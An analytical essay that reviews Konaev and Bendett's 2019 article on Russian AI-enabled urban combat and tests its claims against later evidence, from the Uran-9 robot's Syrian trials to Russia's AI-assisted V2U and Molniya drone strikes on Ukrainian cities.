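# "Russian AI-Enabled Combat: Coming to a City Near You?" by Margarita Konaev and Samuel Bendett (2019)

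## What the article argued and on what evidence

"Russian AI-Enabled Combat: Coming to a City Near You?", by Margarita Konaev and Samuel Bendett, is an article about how artificial intelligence (AI) and related technologies might help the Russian army fight in cities. War on the Rocks, an American website on national security, published it on 31 July 2019. Konaev and Bendett thought that Russia was learning from its war in Syria how to use robots, drones, jamming and propaganda in towns, and that AI could make all of these more effective. The main test of their expectations is the full-scale invasion of Ukraine that Russia began in February 2022, in which much of the fighting has been in and over cities.

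In 2019 Konaev was a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and had written mostly about urban warfare. Bendett followed Russian drones and robots as an adviser at CNA (the Center for Naval Analyses), an American research organisation. They wrote for American readers who, in their view, paid attention only to China. They conceded that Russia had a smaller budget for AI research and fewer private technology firms, but argued that overlooking Russia in military AI would still be a mistake.

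Their other premise was that American soldiers would soon be fighting in cities too. General Mark Milley, then chief of staff of the US Army, had been saying for some years that this was very probable, and the Modern War Institute's *Urban Warfare Project* page quotes him to that effect. According to C4ISRNET's *Urban combat* (2017), Milley expected 85 to 90 percent of humanity to live in dense urban areas by 2050 and thought the army was still built for open country. The United Nations also projected that the urban share would grow, but only to two-thirds.

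### Why armies dislike cities

In urban warfare, buildings block sight and radio signals, and civilians are present. Four months before the article, Konaev explained in *The Future of Urban Warfare in the Age of Megacities* (2019) why this kind of fighting is so demanding. An attacker takes heavy losses and has to leave guards in nearly every building it captures, so it needs far more soldiers than the defender. In the first Chechen war of the 1990s, the Russians found that a five-to-one advantage in soldiers was often not enough. In Mosul, between 3,000 and 5,000 Islamic State fighters held out for nine months against an Iraqi force of nearly 100,000 with American-led air support.

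Konaev concluded that fighting in a city takes away much of the advantage a modern army has over a badly equipped one, because technology helps less there than in the open. Walls interrupt radio and satellite navigation. Overhead cameras show roofs and streets but miss cellars and tunnels. Assault teams split up in corridors and stairwells and lose sight of each other. Civilians limit artillery and air strikes, at least for an army that wants to spare them.

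In the July article, Konaev and Bendett proposed that robotics and machine learning could restore some of what an army loses in a city, by helping it find the enemy, move safely and aim precisely. Most unmanned vehicles of the time worked by remote control, meaning that a person steered throughout, usually over a radio link, and cities break radio links. AI assistance means that software helps with recognition or with the final approach to a target. Autonomy, in the strict sense, means that the machine selects and attacks a target without further human input. The more a machine can do alone, the less it depends on a link to its operator, so AI would be worth more in a city than in a field. Its value therefore depends heavily on which of these levels a given Russian machine had reached. Konaev and Bendett only partly address this problem, and they rarely specify the level.

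Russia knew the toll of urban combat firsthand, having sent troops into urban areas in Chechnya, Dagestan, Georgia, Ukraine and Syria since the mid-1990s. Its worst experience was in Grozny, the Chechen capital. Many junior commanders went in around New Year 1995 without a map of the city, and the army never sealed it off, so fighters and ammunition kept arriving by dozens of unguarded roads. Russia's record is somewhat less urban than the list of countries suggests, though, because by Konaev's own account much of the fighting in eastern Ukraine before 2019 took place in the countryside.

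### From Syria to the American advantage

The argument starts with Syria, where Russia intervened in September 2015 on the side of Bashar al-Assad's government and used the war as a proving ground. Thomas (2020), in *Russian Lessons Learned in Syria*, a study for the American research organisation MITRE, says that Russia tested over 600 pieces of equipment there. President Putin credited 1,200 representatives of 57 defence firms with helping to remove 99 percent of the defects, a figure that warrants some scepticism.

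Drones changed Russian practice the most. Bendett's June 2019 article, *The Rise of Russia's Hi-Tech Military*, gave the Defense Ministry's count of at least 23,000 drone flights and 140,000 flight hours over Syria. The drones found targets and corrected artillery fire, and in Konaev and Bendett's words they let Russia "truly see the battlefield for the first time". They seldom carried out strikes because nearly all were light, unarmed and short-ranged, and Bendett noted that crewed aircraft and artillery still hit most targets.

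To show that the Russian command drew general lessons from this, Konaev and Bendett quote General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the General Staff, who said Syria presented the "contours of future war", which they explain as combat with unmanned systems, robots, precision weapons and information operations. Bendett had used the same quotation in June, citing a report by the Russian broadcaster RT on a speech of March 2018. Russian Defense Policy's *(More) Gerasimov on Future War* (2018) translates the extracts that the army's newspaper printed, which have a different emphasis. In them, Gerasimov credits "independent military specialists" with the view that Syria is the prototype of a new kind of war, whose main feature is that hostile states act covertly without joining the fight. He mentions robots and electronic warfare later, as trends in war generally. Konaev and Bendett seem to have combined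 these trends with the description of Syria.

Gerasimov also had his own reasons to talk up technology. In Defense One's *Russian Military Chief Lays Out the Kremlin’s High-Tech War Plans* (2018), the Russia specialist Mark Galeotti called the general "a lobbyist as much as a soldier", who was defending a shrinking budget and wanted to steer it away from old-fashioned hardware. The speech is good evidence of what the General Staff wanted to buy, but weaker evidence of what the army could do.

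Konaev and Bendett then discuss the technology under two headings. The first, robotics and autonomous systems, covers unmanned ground vehicles (ground robots, usually operated remotely), drones and small sensors, powered suits for infantry, and electronic warfare, which is the jamming, interception or imitation of radio signals. It also covers command and control, the people, procedures and software by which commanders learn what is happening and direct their forces. The Defense Ministry had announced several AI projects for command and control, and they reasoned that a system of that kind, if Russia used it in a city, could coordinate soldiers, drones, robots and jammers.

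The other heading, information operations, covers efforts to shape what soldiers, civilians or governments believe, using true or false messages. Konaev and Bendett discuss operations in the war zone separately from those aimed at the enemy's public at home. Their chief example from Syria is Aleppo where, by Russia's own assessment, its "information work with the population" freed whole neighbourhoods without a fight and allowed more than 130,000 civilians to leave. Thomas found the same belief in the writings of General Aleksandr Dvornikov, who had commanded the Russian force in Syria, but also describes the usual method of taking a town, which was to surround it, cut off supplies, attack from several sides and pound what resisted with artillery and aircraft. Thomas cites a Russian analyst who attributed the defection of 7,000 fighters to both firepower and psychological pressure. People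 who gave up after a siege may have done so for reasons other than Russia's information work.

Konaev and Bendett write that more AI in drones, robots and command "could potentially undermine" American superiority, then make the stronger claim that Russian advances already "threaten to erode" it. They end by granting that Russia "will probably not lead the world in AI" but warn against underestimating it. This conclusion is hard to dispute and nearly as hard to test, though the article's specific claims are easier to check.

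### Sorting the evidence

Konaev and Bendett mix equipment that had already been used in a war with equipment that had only been announced in press releases. The table groups the equipment by its status in July 2019.

| Standing | What the authors listed | AI in it |
|---|---|---|
| In use in Syria or Ukraine | Mine-clearing and scouting robots; reconnaissance drones; text messages to Ukrainian soldiers and their families; media campaigns | None that they mention |
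| Tried without success, or use uncertain | Uran-9 combat robot; Glaz, a camera on a parachute; Leer-3, a drone system that takes over phone signals | None that they mention, though they suggest AI might have helped the Uran-9 |
| Announced or in development | Shturm and Nerehta ground robots; powered exoskeletons; control systems for air defence and for forces in Crimea; analysis of satellite images | Promised for the control systems and the images, "supposedly" on trial in the Nerehta, a rumour for the exoskeletons |
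| Imagined by the authors | Face recognition for troops in a city; forged videos of atrocities; machine-written propaganda; one AI system directing a whole urban force | Essential to all of it |

The more AI a claim in the article involves, the less evidence supports it. Konaev and Bendett do not describe any of the technology they place on a battlefield as containing AI. They do give examples of working AI, such as the face recognition of the Moscow firm NtechLab, which won an American government prize in 2017, and the machine learning that helped Russian influence campaigns tailor messages to particular groups. Neither of these was a weapon of urban combat.

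To their credit, Konaev and Bendett mostly reflect this in their wording. They write "supposedly" twice, "reportedly", "presumably" and "rumors" once each, "potentially" four times, and "may" in the sense of possibility five times. They use "supposedly" for two claims about ground robots, that the Nerehta was a test-bed for AI and that the Uran-9 had entered service. The title suggests a stronger claim than the text makes, but a careful reader could have drawn up the table from these hedges alone.

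Konaev and Bendett drop their usual hedging when they write that the next generations of Ratnik, the Russian infantryman's standard kit, "will feature active exoskeletons". An exoskeleton is a frame that a soldier wears to help carry weight. A passive one has only levers and joints, while an active one adds motors and a battery. A Russian defence official had promised active exoskeletons in August 2018, but according to TASS (2018) the official also said that the kit "may be created by 2025", and Konaev and Bendett omit that uncertainty. The exoskeleton Russia had tried in the field was passive. Rostec (2018), the state arms corporation, reported that special units had tested a carbon-fibre frame for loads of up to 50 kg in 2017 and 2018, and stressed that it had no electronics, which leaves no place for AI. DFRLab's *Russian Exoskeletons on the Fast Track to the Battlefield* found few pictures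 to confirm even the passive version's alleged use by engineers clearing mines in Palmyra.

The powered suit kept being delayed. Five weeks before the article came out, Rostec (2019) announced that development of the new kit, now called Sotnik, would not begin until 2020. In December 2020, the Defense Ministry had still not approved requirements for an active exoskeleton, according to Shephard Media's *Active exoskeleton could play role in Russian soldier modernisation* (2020). Development has been slow elsewhere too. In December 2026, Ruitenberg's *Exoskeleton maker Edgerun close to sales to Ukraine and US, CEO says* (2026) described a hip-mounted walking aid that its maker was still only close to selling to the Ukrainian and American forces.

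### What the authors conceded, and what MITRE saw

Konaev and Bendett identify several weak points. Any AI-directed force depends on secure communications between machines, soldiers and command posts. Unmanned vehicles still need fuel, ammunition and repair, and nobody had fully worked out how they should operate alongside troops. Bendett is blunter about industry in his June article, where he reports that the long-range Altius drone missed its 2018 date after its first developer spent the budget, and that other projects were years late. Chatham House's *Advanced military technology in Russia* (2021), to which Bendett contributed, still found it uncertain whether Russia could keep up with its competitors.

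Konaev and Bendett's largest concession is that Russia might choose not to fight in cities. In Syria, it sent small special forces contingents and left the heaviest ground combat, including in towns, to allied militias and private contractors. This possibility weakens their argument more than they acknowledge, and Thomas's study helps show why.

Thomas worked mainly from Russian military journals and newspapers, and he says little about AI. The main exception is the Zavet, a control vehicle "with artificial intelligence elements" that ranks enemy tanks by the threat they pose and passes their coordinates to anti-tank crews. Air power contributed most to the campaign. For the fighting in cities, Thomas describes teams of riflemen and engineers who blow holes in walls, and armoured bulldozers that push banks of earth forward so that tanks can fire from behind them.

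The study does discuss robots, but largely as a plan. Thomas summarises a 2017 article by the Russian military writer P. A. Dul'nev, in which heavy robots break through obstacles, medium and light ones cover them, and small remote-controlled platforms carry explosives up to the target. Dul'nev also wrote that each type of robot had its own control system, so they worked together badly, that their radio links needed protection from jamming, and that the reconnaissance models could not detect underground passages. Konaev and Bendett mention much the same obstacles in a sentence or two.

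The two accounts agree on small devices, but Thomas is more definite. Konaev and Bendett write that soldiers "presumably" tested the Glaz in Syria. Thomas reports the test as a fact and adds that a hand-held launcher sends the camera 300 metres up, and that the camera views about half a square kilometre on the way down. But the source is a Russian government newspaper, and Thomas observes that the only first-hand commentary on the campaign came from media under Russian or Syrian control. Since all three authors drew on those media, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

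Thomas also shows more clearly who learned what. Russian advisers served in every Syrian battalion, brigade and division and essentially planned the operations, while one Russian newspaper put Wagner, the main contractor, at 2,000 people. Russian officers gained practice in planning sieges and directing fire, and engineers tested their equipment in the field. Ordinary Russian infantry probably got little practice in taking a city street by street alongside robots and drones, which is the kind of fighting Konaev and Bendett had in mind.

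## The Uran-9 in Syria and Russian ground robots since

The Uran-9 was Russia's best-known attempt to put a robot into that kind of fighting. It is the size of a small tank and carries a 30 mm automatic cannon, a machine gun, anti-tank missiles and thermobaric rockets, which kill mainly by blast and heat. An operator steers it by radio. Bendett (2018), in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots*, gave its designed control range as up to 3 km, or 6 km for a team of several vehicles. Before news of its Syrian trial came out, Russia's state arms exporter was promoting the robot as well suited to counter-terrorism and use in cities, according to Defence Blog's *Russia begins promoting Uran-9 combat robotic system*.

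The ground robots that did useful work in Syria were simpler than the Uran-9. The Uran-6 is a remote-controlled mine-clearing vehicle, which Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's army of robots* traces to a Croatian design. The Scarab and the Sphera are small vehicles that Konaev and Bendett present as scouts, while Chatham House lists both as short-range mine-clearing robots. All three did slow work with an operator nearby, usually not under fire. A mine-clearing robot that loses its radio link stops and waits, and little harm is done, but an armed robot that stops in a street is a target.

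Konaev and Bendett wrote in 2019 that Russia had used "a broad range" of ground robots in Syria, for logistics and combat as well as demining. But in mid-2024 Bendett wrote in *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War* that Russia had made no significant use of combat or logistics robots in Syria, and he described the Scarab and Sphera trials as limited.

### What Anisimov reported

Andrei Anisimov, a senior researcher at the Defense Ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute, presented the results of the Uran-9's trial at a conference in April 2018. Among low-rise buildings, the operator could control the robot from only 300 to 500 metres away, compared with a design range of 3,000 metres.

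Operators also lost control of the robot 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. A robot left uncontrolled in a contested street for ninety minutes is probably lost. Bendett does not give the total running time, so the failure rate cannot be calculated.

Buildings shorten the range because the radio frequencies that carry live video travel in roughly straight lines. In open country, an operator with a raised antenna can keep a clear path to the vehicle for kilometres. In a town, walls absorb part of the signal and reflect the rest, so copies arrive slightly out of step and interfere with each other. The robot's antenna is only a couple of metres above the street, so buildings get in the way at almost every corner. A drone avoids much of the problem by flying above the roofs. Anisimov's figures were for low buildings, and taller ones would presumably have shortened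 the range further. At 300 metres the operator is also within range of enemy machine guns, and much of the reason for using a robot is to keep its operator out of danger.

The Uran-9's cannon also fired late or not at all, and it could fire only when the vehicle was stationary. The weapons and sights were not stabilised, and the rollers and suspension springs had problems. The optics could identify targets only within 2 km and detected enemy sights poorly. Bendett later noticed signs of some of these problems in an earlier official video, which showed the Uran-9 in a large open field, firing its machine guns on the move but its cannon only at a standstill.

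All of this comes from one conference report, which Bendett qualified with "if true". It is also unclear how much the robot was used in combat, because one complaint is about interference over a "test range". Still, a ministry researcher had little reason to invent faults in a Russian weapon.

Konaev and Bendett cover the trial in a few sentences. They report that the robot failed in a "near-urban combat" mission and that its operator had trouble understanding the battlefield through its sensors. They leave out the control range, the interruptions and the cannon, which Bendett had written about thirteen months earlier. They also leave out the forecast by Anisimov, a Russian military researcher, that unmanned systems would be unable to fight effectively for another 10 to 15 years, or until 2028 at the earliest. In the meantime, he thought they were fit for storming fixed, well-defended positions,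 preferably once, alongside other troops and with a repair crew close by. Konaev and Bendett keep the advice about fixed targets but replace the forecast with "in the near future". They may have dropped the forecast only to save space, but readers of an article about robots coming to cities would have wanted to know about it.

### Which faults software could cure

Konaev and Bendett infer from the operator's difficulties that the Uran-9 needed a system that could analyse the fight and orient itself, "perhaps something that a limited AI application can do". The table compares this idea with the faults Anisimov listed.

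| Fault in the trial | Where it lay | What software could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Control at 300 to 500 m only, with 19 interruptions | Radio | Let the vehicle drive on or turn back alone, without restoring the link |
| Operator could not follow events on the screens | Interpreting camera and sensor data | Mark likely targets and map the surroundings |
| Targets identifiable only within 2 km, enemy sights missed | Optics | Improve recognition a little, within what the lens captures |
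| Cannon unreliable and usable only at a standstill, nothing stabilised | Mechanics | Almost nothing without new hardware |
| Faulty rollers and suspension springs | Mechanics | Nothing |

The inference fits the operator's problem well but the radio problem only in part. Anisimov similarly asked for highly autonomous navigation units that would work without satellites, but also for secure radio channels and better optics. Defense One's *Russia’s Military Is Writing an Armed-Robot Playbook*, from November 2019, also lists greater autonomy among the lessons of Syria.

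Software that brings a stranded vehicle home is "limited" AI, but a vehicle that keeps fighting while the link is down has to choose and attack targets by itself, which is autonomy in the strict sense. Anisimov said that telling friend from foe was an unsolved problem for such machines everywhere. The Russian ministry did not officially want such autonomy. In *Inside Russia's Robot Army*, a Breaking Defense interview from April 2021, Bendett said that the ministry's statements described a human "firmly in the loop to make the final strike decision". AI of the kind Konaev and Bendett had in mind might have saved some robots and helped their operators, but the Uran-9 would still have been a poor fighting vehicle.

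### After January 2019

Konaev and Bendett also reported the ministry's claim that it had solved the major problems and was "supposedly" accepting the Uran-9 into service as of January 2019. That was about nine months after Anisimov's report, a short time to fix the radio, cannon, optics and running gear. Little in the later record supports the claim.

In November 2019, Defense One reported that nearly all of the Uran-9's major systems had failed in Syria. Russia's defense ministry was then asking arms firms to propose tactics for robots in urban and coastal fighting because, according to a Russian state news agency, the armed forces had virtually no unified concept for using them. The ministry did not announce its first unit with strike robots until April 2021, and the unit was to have five Uran-9 systems, or 20 vehicles, according to Robotics 24/7's *10 Ground Robots in Development and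 Testing for Military Applications*.

That same month, Bendett told Breaking Defense that Russian sources described the Uran-9 as able to reach and destroy a target by itself, but that all public data on its testing "still shows a human operator directing the vehicle". Its use in Syria had also shown that it was lightly armoured and a burden to supply. In September 2021 it took part in the Zapad exercise, where it "destroyed" enemy units at 3 to 5 km, but Bendett describes this as a scripted drill. He also cites an October 2021 Janes report that Russia planned mass testing of the Uran-9 in 2022, three years after its supposed acceptance.

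In early 2023, a year into the full-scale war, Bendett asked in a Modern War Institute article why Russia's combat robots were absent from the fighting. The ministry had bought Uran-9s in 2021 but had made nothing public about their use apart from the Zapad exercise. He thought the most likely explanation was that the technology was not ready for a battlefield with so many countermeasures. He had been sceptical of the Uran-9 in 2018 and was again from 2021. His 2019 article with Konaev is the most hopeful thing he wrote about it, though it qualifies its account with "supposedly".

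The other ground robots in the article did no better. The Shturm, a heavy robot on a T-72 tank chassis, was the one Russia designed specifically for fighting in cities. Bendett wrote in 2024 that the war in Ukraine seemed to be exactly what the Shturm was meant for, but that the robot had never materialised, possibly because the army was sending every available tank to the front. The smaller Nerehta, the supposed test-bed for AI, appeared at the Zapad military exercise with a heavy machine gun and a grenade launcher, but Bendett found no sign of it in Ukraine.

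Most Russian work on ground autonomy went into the Marker, a three-ton vehicle that the article does not mention. In 2021, several Markers drove themselves across forested terrain to a chosen destination. In February 2023 Dmitry Rogozin, a former head of the Russian space agency, announced that some had arrived in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine and promised to load them with images of targets so they could recognise enemy tanks. Bendett suspected that the announcement was partly self-promotion. By May 2024 he had found no published results, and he noted that training data for a battlefield like Ukraine's was hard to assemble.

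### Has the Uran-9 fought in Ukraine?

Two articles disagree about whether Russia's older ground robots are in operational use at the front, though both draw on the same report, published on 1 May 2026 by StateWatch, a Ukrainian anti-corruption centre. Khomenko, in *Russia Floods Front Lines in Ukraine With 20+ Types of Ground Robots*, wrote that the Uran-9, the Marker and the Nerehta, once demonstration models, now had operational roles there. Levytska (2026), in *Russia uses at least 20 types of ground robotic systems*, wrote that these older projects "remained largely demonstrative" and that the robots now at the front are different ones.

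Levytska is almost certainly right. StateWatch writes in its summary that the products of the old state arms plants either never reached the front or saw limited use there. Bendett found no deployment of the Uran-9 as of mid-2024, and Ukrainska Pravda reported in 2026 that it had disappeared from view. "Limited use" could include a quiet test, but a robot the size of a small tank would be hard to hide on a front that drones film day and night.

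### The cheap robots that came instead

The Uran-6 is the only robot in the article with a clear record of use in Ukraine. Russian engineers cleared mines with it in Mariupol and lost one there. According to Bendett, they brought it in only after other troops had removed any threat from the area.

FPV drones changed the army's needs. These are small, cheap drones that a pilot flies through an onboard camera, and they often carry explosives. They created a "kill zone" 10 to 15 km deep along the front, where trucks and ambulances rarely survive. In 2023, Russian units began trying out small ground robots, most of them modified Chinese machines, to carry supplies in and bring the wounded and dead out.

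The Kurier followed in 2024. It is a low tracked vehicle that can carry cargo, a machine gun, a grenade launcher or mine-laying gear. The basic platform cost about a million roubles, or $11,000, while the Platforma-M, an older armed robot that the ministry had developed, cost about six million. According to The Insider, experience with the Uran-9 and Uran-6 in Syria informed the Kurier's design. Ukrainska Pravda and Bendett both say the Kurier originated with volunteers outside the arms industry, so if its designers did learn from Syria, they may have learned mainly what to avoid.

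The Kurier's first known assault went much as Anisimov might have predicted. A Russian soldier claimed that several Kuriers had surprised Ukrainian defenders in their trenches and caused casualties, but footage from 29 March 2024, possibly of the same attack, shows Ukrainian FPV drones finding and destroying the robots.

By 2026, StateWatch had identified 32 models of Russian ground robot and recorded at least 20 of them in combat. Manufacturers were delivering the most common models in quantities from dozens to hundreds. Levytska quotes the report's finding that "all machines currently used on the front remain remotely controlled". The Uran-9 was also remotely controlled when Russia tested it in Syria, before the article was published.

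They also had the Uran-9's radio problem. For a time Russian units got around it with Starlink, the satellite internet service, which gave operators a stable link at any distance. In February 2026 most units lost access and had to return to ordinary radio, which hills block and Ukrainian electronic warfare disrupts. Ukrainska Pravda describes the substitutes: chains of signal repeaters, small drones that escort the vehicle, fibre-optic cables that may snap, and in a few cases a soldier who rides on the robot and drives it.

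Ukrainska Pravda also obtained internal Russian documents that describe these robots' faulty running gear, overheating electronics, failing cameras and batteries, and trouble moving in the rain. According to one document, each robot travelled an average of 3 km a week, so they were probably working well behind the front. A Ukrainian commander who had met Russian robots in battle called their use "experimental".

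### Ukraine's robots by comparison

Ukraine has used ground robots far more than Russia. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, counted over 100,000 missions in 2026 by 20 August. Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, reported 31,398 in October, more than four times the figure for January. Units log each successful mission in Delta, the Ukrainian army's battlefield information system, and earn points that buy equipment. The count therefore leaves out failures, and the points give units a good reason to record every trip. No comparable Russian count exists, but one Ukrainian evacuation near Pokrovsk in March 2026 covered about 24 km in 12 hours, a distance that would take eight weeks at the average rate in the Russian document.

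Robots in Ukraine have been most useful for resupplying soldiers, and very little of their work is combat. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, one of the leading users, about 95 percent of robot tasks are deliveries or evacuations and only 2 percent are combat. Robots suit this work because units can accept losing them. When one Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, Russian forces destroyed six robots on the way to him, and the seventh brought him back. Konaev and Bendett included logistics among the uses of ground robots, but they were more interested in armed ones and discussed resupply mainly as a problem that robots would cause.

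Armed robots occasionally fight. In July 2026 a Ukrainian sea drone landed a robot on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where it engaged targets with a machine gun and an AI-assisted targeting system. This is closer to what Konaev and Bendett imagined than anything a Russian ground robot is known to have done, though the robot was Ukrainian and fought on a strip of coast rather than in a city.

In early November, Russian Telegram channels reported a much larger attack near Lyman, in the Donetsk region. According to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, the channels counted 28 Ukrainian robots: 18 with anti-tank launchers, two with automatic grenade launchers and eight carrying explosives to detonate at the Russian positions. They claimed that Russian forces had repelled the attack. This is the Russian side's account, but Axe (2026),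 in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, also concluded that Russian drones had beaten the robots, though he thought a later attempt might get through. Anisimov's forecast has held up fairly well so far, at least for robots that attack without infantry.

### Counting Russian losses

Counts of Russian ground robots lost range from 69 to over 4,000, mainly because they measure different things. The lowest comes from Oryx, a website that lists only losses visible in public photos and videos. In May 2026, Ukrainska Pravda cited Oryx's figures of 69 Russian and 247 Ukrainian robots lost, and took the gap as a sign that Ukraine uses them more widely. That is plausible, but much of the footage never leaves military systems, and a small robot is hard to identify after an explosion, so the Oryx figure is best read as a minimum.

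Ukraine's General Staff publishes estimates of Russian losses since February 2022, but it added ground robots only on 3 May 2026, starting at 1,306 (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine just added a new line to its Russian-losses ledger*, 2026). The tally was 3,213 on 23 November (Vivdych, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, 2026) and 3,306 on 5 December (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Total russian combat losses in Ukraine as of December 5, 2026*, 2026).

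The highest count is for 2026 alone. Ukrinform's *Підрозділи безпілотних систем цьогоріч уразили понад 4000 російських НРК* (2026) gives the ministry's figure of 4,073 robots that drone units had destroyed or disabled by 23 November, all recorded on video in Delta and checked by specialists. Russian crews repair some disabled robots at their positions, so the same robot could be hit and counted again.

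Between early May and 23 November, the General Staff added 1,907 robots to its tally, while the drone units recorded about 2,880 hits. That is roughly two losses for every three hits, as would be expected if the General Staff leaves out most robots that were only damaged. Both counts come from a country at war, which has an interest in reporting high numbers.

Monthly hits fell from 460 in January to 215 in March, around the time Russian units lost Starlink, then rose to 511 in August. Spring mud or a change in Ukrainian targets could explain part of this. But if the figures roughly reflect how many robots Russia sent out, its units had found ways to operate without Starlink by late summer, and the average of 3 km a week may already be out of date.

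## AI drones over Ukrainian cities and the software behind them

Russia's ground robots stayed under remote control, but by 2026 some of its drones were attacking Ukrainian cities without an operator. Konaev and Bendett had treated Russia's drones in Syria as spotters and expected AI mainly in command and control. The Defense Ministry was then connecting early-warning radars with S-300 and S-400 air-defence missiles into a single "armored fist", with AI to help analyse the data, and had announced a similar network for the aircraft, helicopters and missile batteries in Crimea. The urban control system Konaev and Bendett imagined would have depended on secure communications.

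Secure communications are scarce in Ukraine because both armies jam radio links and satellite navigation. Russian developers responded by putting more software on the drones so that they could finish an attack after losing contact. Some later drones carry no radio, so nobody can direct them once they are in the air. They have little in common with the centrally commanded force that Konaev and Bendett imagined.

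### The Lancet and the Molniya

Russian drones first gained AI assistance for the final approach to a target. The Lancet, which costs about $50,000, is a loitering munition, a drone that waits in the air for a target and then dives into it. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a Lancet operator who can switch on a feature called "Ira" for the last part of the attack. Ira appears to be the same software that the Lancet's manufacturer, ZALA Aero, sells for civilian drones that inspect energy installations and look for fires.

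By then, a crew at a ground station has already picked the target from a reconnaissance drone's video and sent its coordinates and picture to the Lancet. ZALA Aero also says Lancets have hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked like a human pilot's.

The Molniya does similar work much more cheaply. Volunteers built the first ones in garages from foam and plywood for about $300 each, and the state paid for mass production once the design had proved effective. The operator locks on to a target, and the software then uses contrast and movement to follow whatever stands out in that part of the picture. If jamming cuts the link, the drone keeps going. The basic version cannot identify the type of object it is following, so the operator alone must judge whether the target is a tank or a tractor. In September 2025, Russian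 forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and 400 Lancets.

For much of this period, outside observers doubted that AI mattered at the front. In a May 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), Bendett wrote that it was hard to tell whether the Russian ministry had used AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine, and warned that Russia's claims usually exceed its capacity. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) published *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* on 2 June 2025. The title fairly described most drones at the time, but Russia was already flying one that made greater use of AI.

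### How autonomous is the V2U?

The V2U is a small attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kg and a range of 40 to 60 km, or more than 100 km with a petrol engine. Its motors and batteries are Chinese, and its computer is a Jetson Orin, a module that the American chipmaker Nvidia makes for robots and cameras. The drone measures its height with a laser and follows the terrain, so it can fly low without satellite navigation.

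The V2U reportedly recognises targets with YOLOv5, a freely available image-recognition network. Developers train the network on many labelled pictures, and it then draws a box around each object it recognises in a video frame, with a label and a confidence score. CSIS says the V2U recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion rather than by category. This is odd, because YOLOv5 normally assigns objects to categories. Either way, it is much easier to tell a lorry from a building than to tell a military lorry from a civilian one.

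CSIS judges that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", referring to the V2U drone. It bases this on missing radio equipment, a computer powerful enough to recognise targets, and how the drones behave in flight.

V2U drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained modems for mobile phone networks, which suggests that operators could still watch or steer them at least part of the time. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or any other means of outside communication, so operators could not have watched or steered them after launch.

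In May 2025, seven V2U drones reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. CSIS takes this as a sign that the drones selected their target as a group. But drones recovered a month or two later still carried modems, so an operator may have ordered the change.

The evidence for swarming is also indirect. Six or seven V2Us fly in a staggered formation with distinctive painted markings on their wings, and when air defences shoot one down, the others scatter and regroup. CSIS infers that the drones may recognise each other by the markings, which would let them coordinate without radio.

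A missing modem shows that nobody is steering the V2U, but not that the drone selects its own target. An older cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates has no operator either. The V2U would be autonomous in the strict sense if its recognition software selected what to hit. The evidence for this is good for the late 2025 version and weaker for earlier ones.

### Gas stations in Kharkiv

In spring 2026, Russia used the V2U against Kharkiv, Ukraine's second-largest city. On 4 May the mayor, Ihor Terekhov, said that Russian forces had carried out 15 drone attacks on 11 gas stations in a week, according to the local outlet Gwara Media (2026). They hit some stations twice, and some drones fell nearby without exploding. Terekhov said the drones were V2Us that used AI to identify gas stations, and that the aim was to sow panic. The attacks reached about 8 percent of the 143 stations that were working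 in the city in February, and no fuel shortage followed.

A gas station does not move, and anyone can find its position on a map, so a drone does not need AI to choose one as a target. But AI can guide the drone there when jamming has made satellite navigation useless, and then help it find the right spot to hit. The Kharkiv attacks are therefore better evidence that the V2U can navigate a jammed city than that it selects its own targets. The mayor's figures also don't include how many drones Russia launched, so they can't be used to calculate how often the V2U succeeds.

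### The Zaporizhzhia strike

Russia then put similar equipment on the much cheaper Molniya. Zakharchenko (2026) reported on 3 July, in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, that Russia had begun deploying an autonomous version in large numbers in the Zaporizhzhia region of south-eastern Ukraine, and that ordinary drone detectors might miss it.

Three days later, one of these drones exploded near a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times investigated the strike, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and The Insider summarised its findings in August.

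Russian operators had sent the drone to a particular gas station. Its software was supposed to select the exact point to hit on the final stretch, and its developers had trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building next to the station and exploded there.

The people who launched the drone had thus already chosen a civilian site in a city, and the software only had to select which part of it to strike. The deaths occurred because the drone failed to avoid an obstacle, and there is no sign that the software mistook a person for a target. In Syria, buildings had cut the Uran-9's radio link. A drone with no radio avoids that problem, but it still has to fly around buildings.

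The investigation relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage of this drone and other Molniyas that had struck the city. Some of their findings prove more than others.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna for an operator, and no radio signals from a group of about six drones | Nobody was steering | The drone could have been flying to fixed coordinates |
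| A Jetson Orin computer and a camera | The drone could run recognition software in flight | Whether it did so |
| Stored images of the terrain | It could stay on course without satellites | How it chose a target |
| Code showing the kinds of object to recognise and attack | It could select a target by itself | Whether it had selected one before it hit the building |

The code is the most important evidence, and the description of it comes from the Ukrainian side. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed its product. The published article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Full autonomy is still the most likely explanation, because the findings are consistent with each other and Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July.

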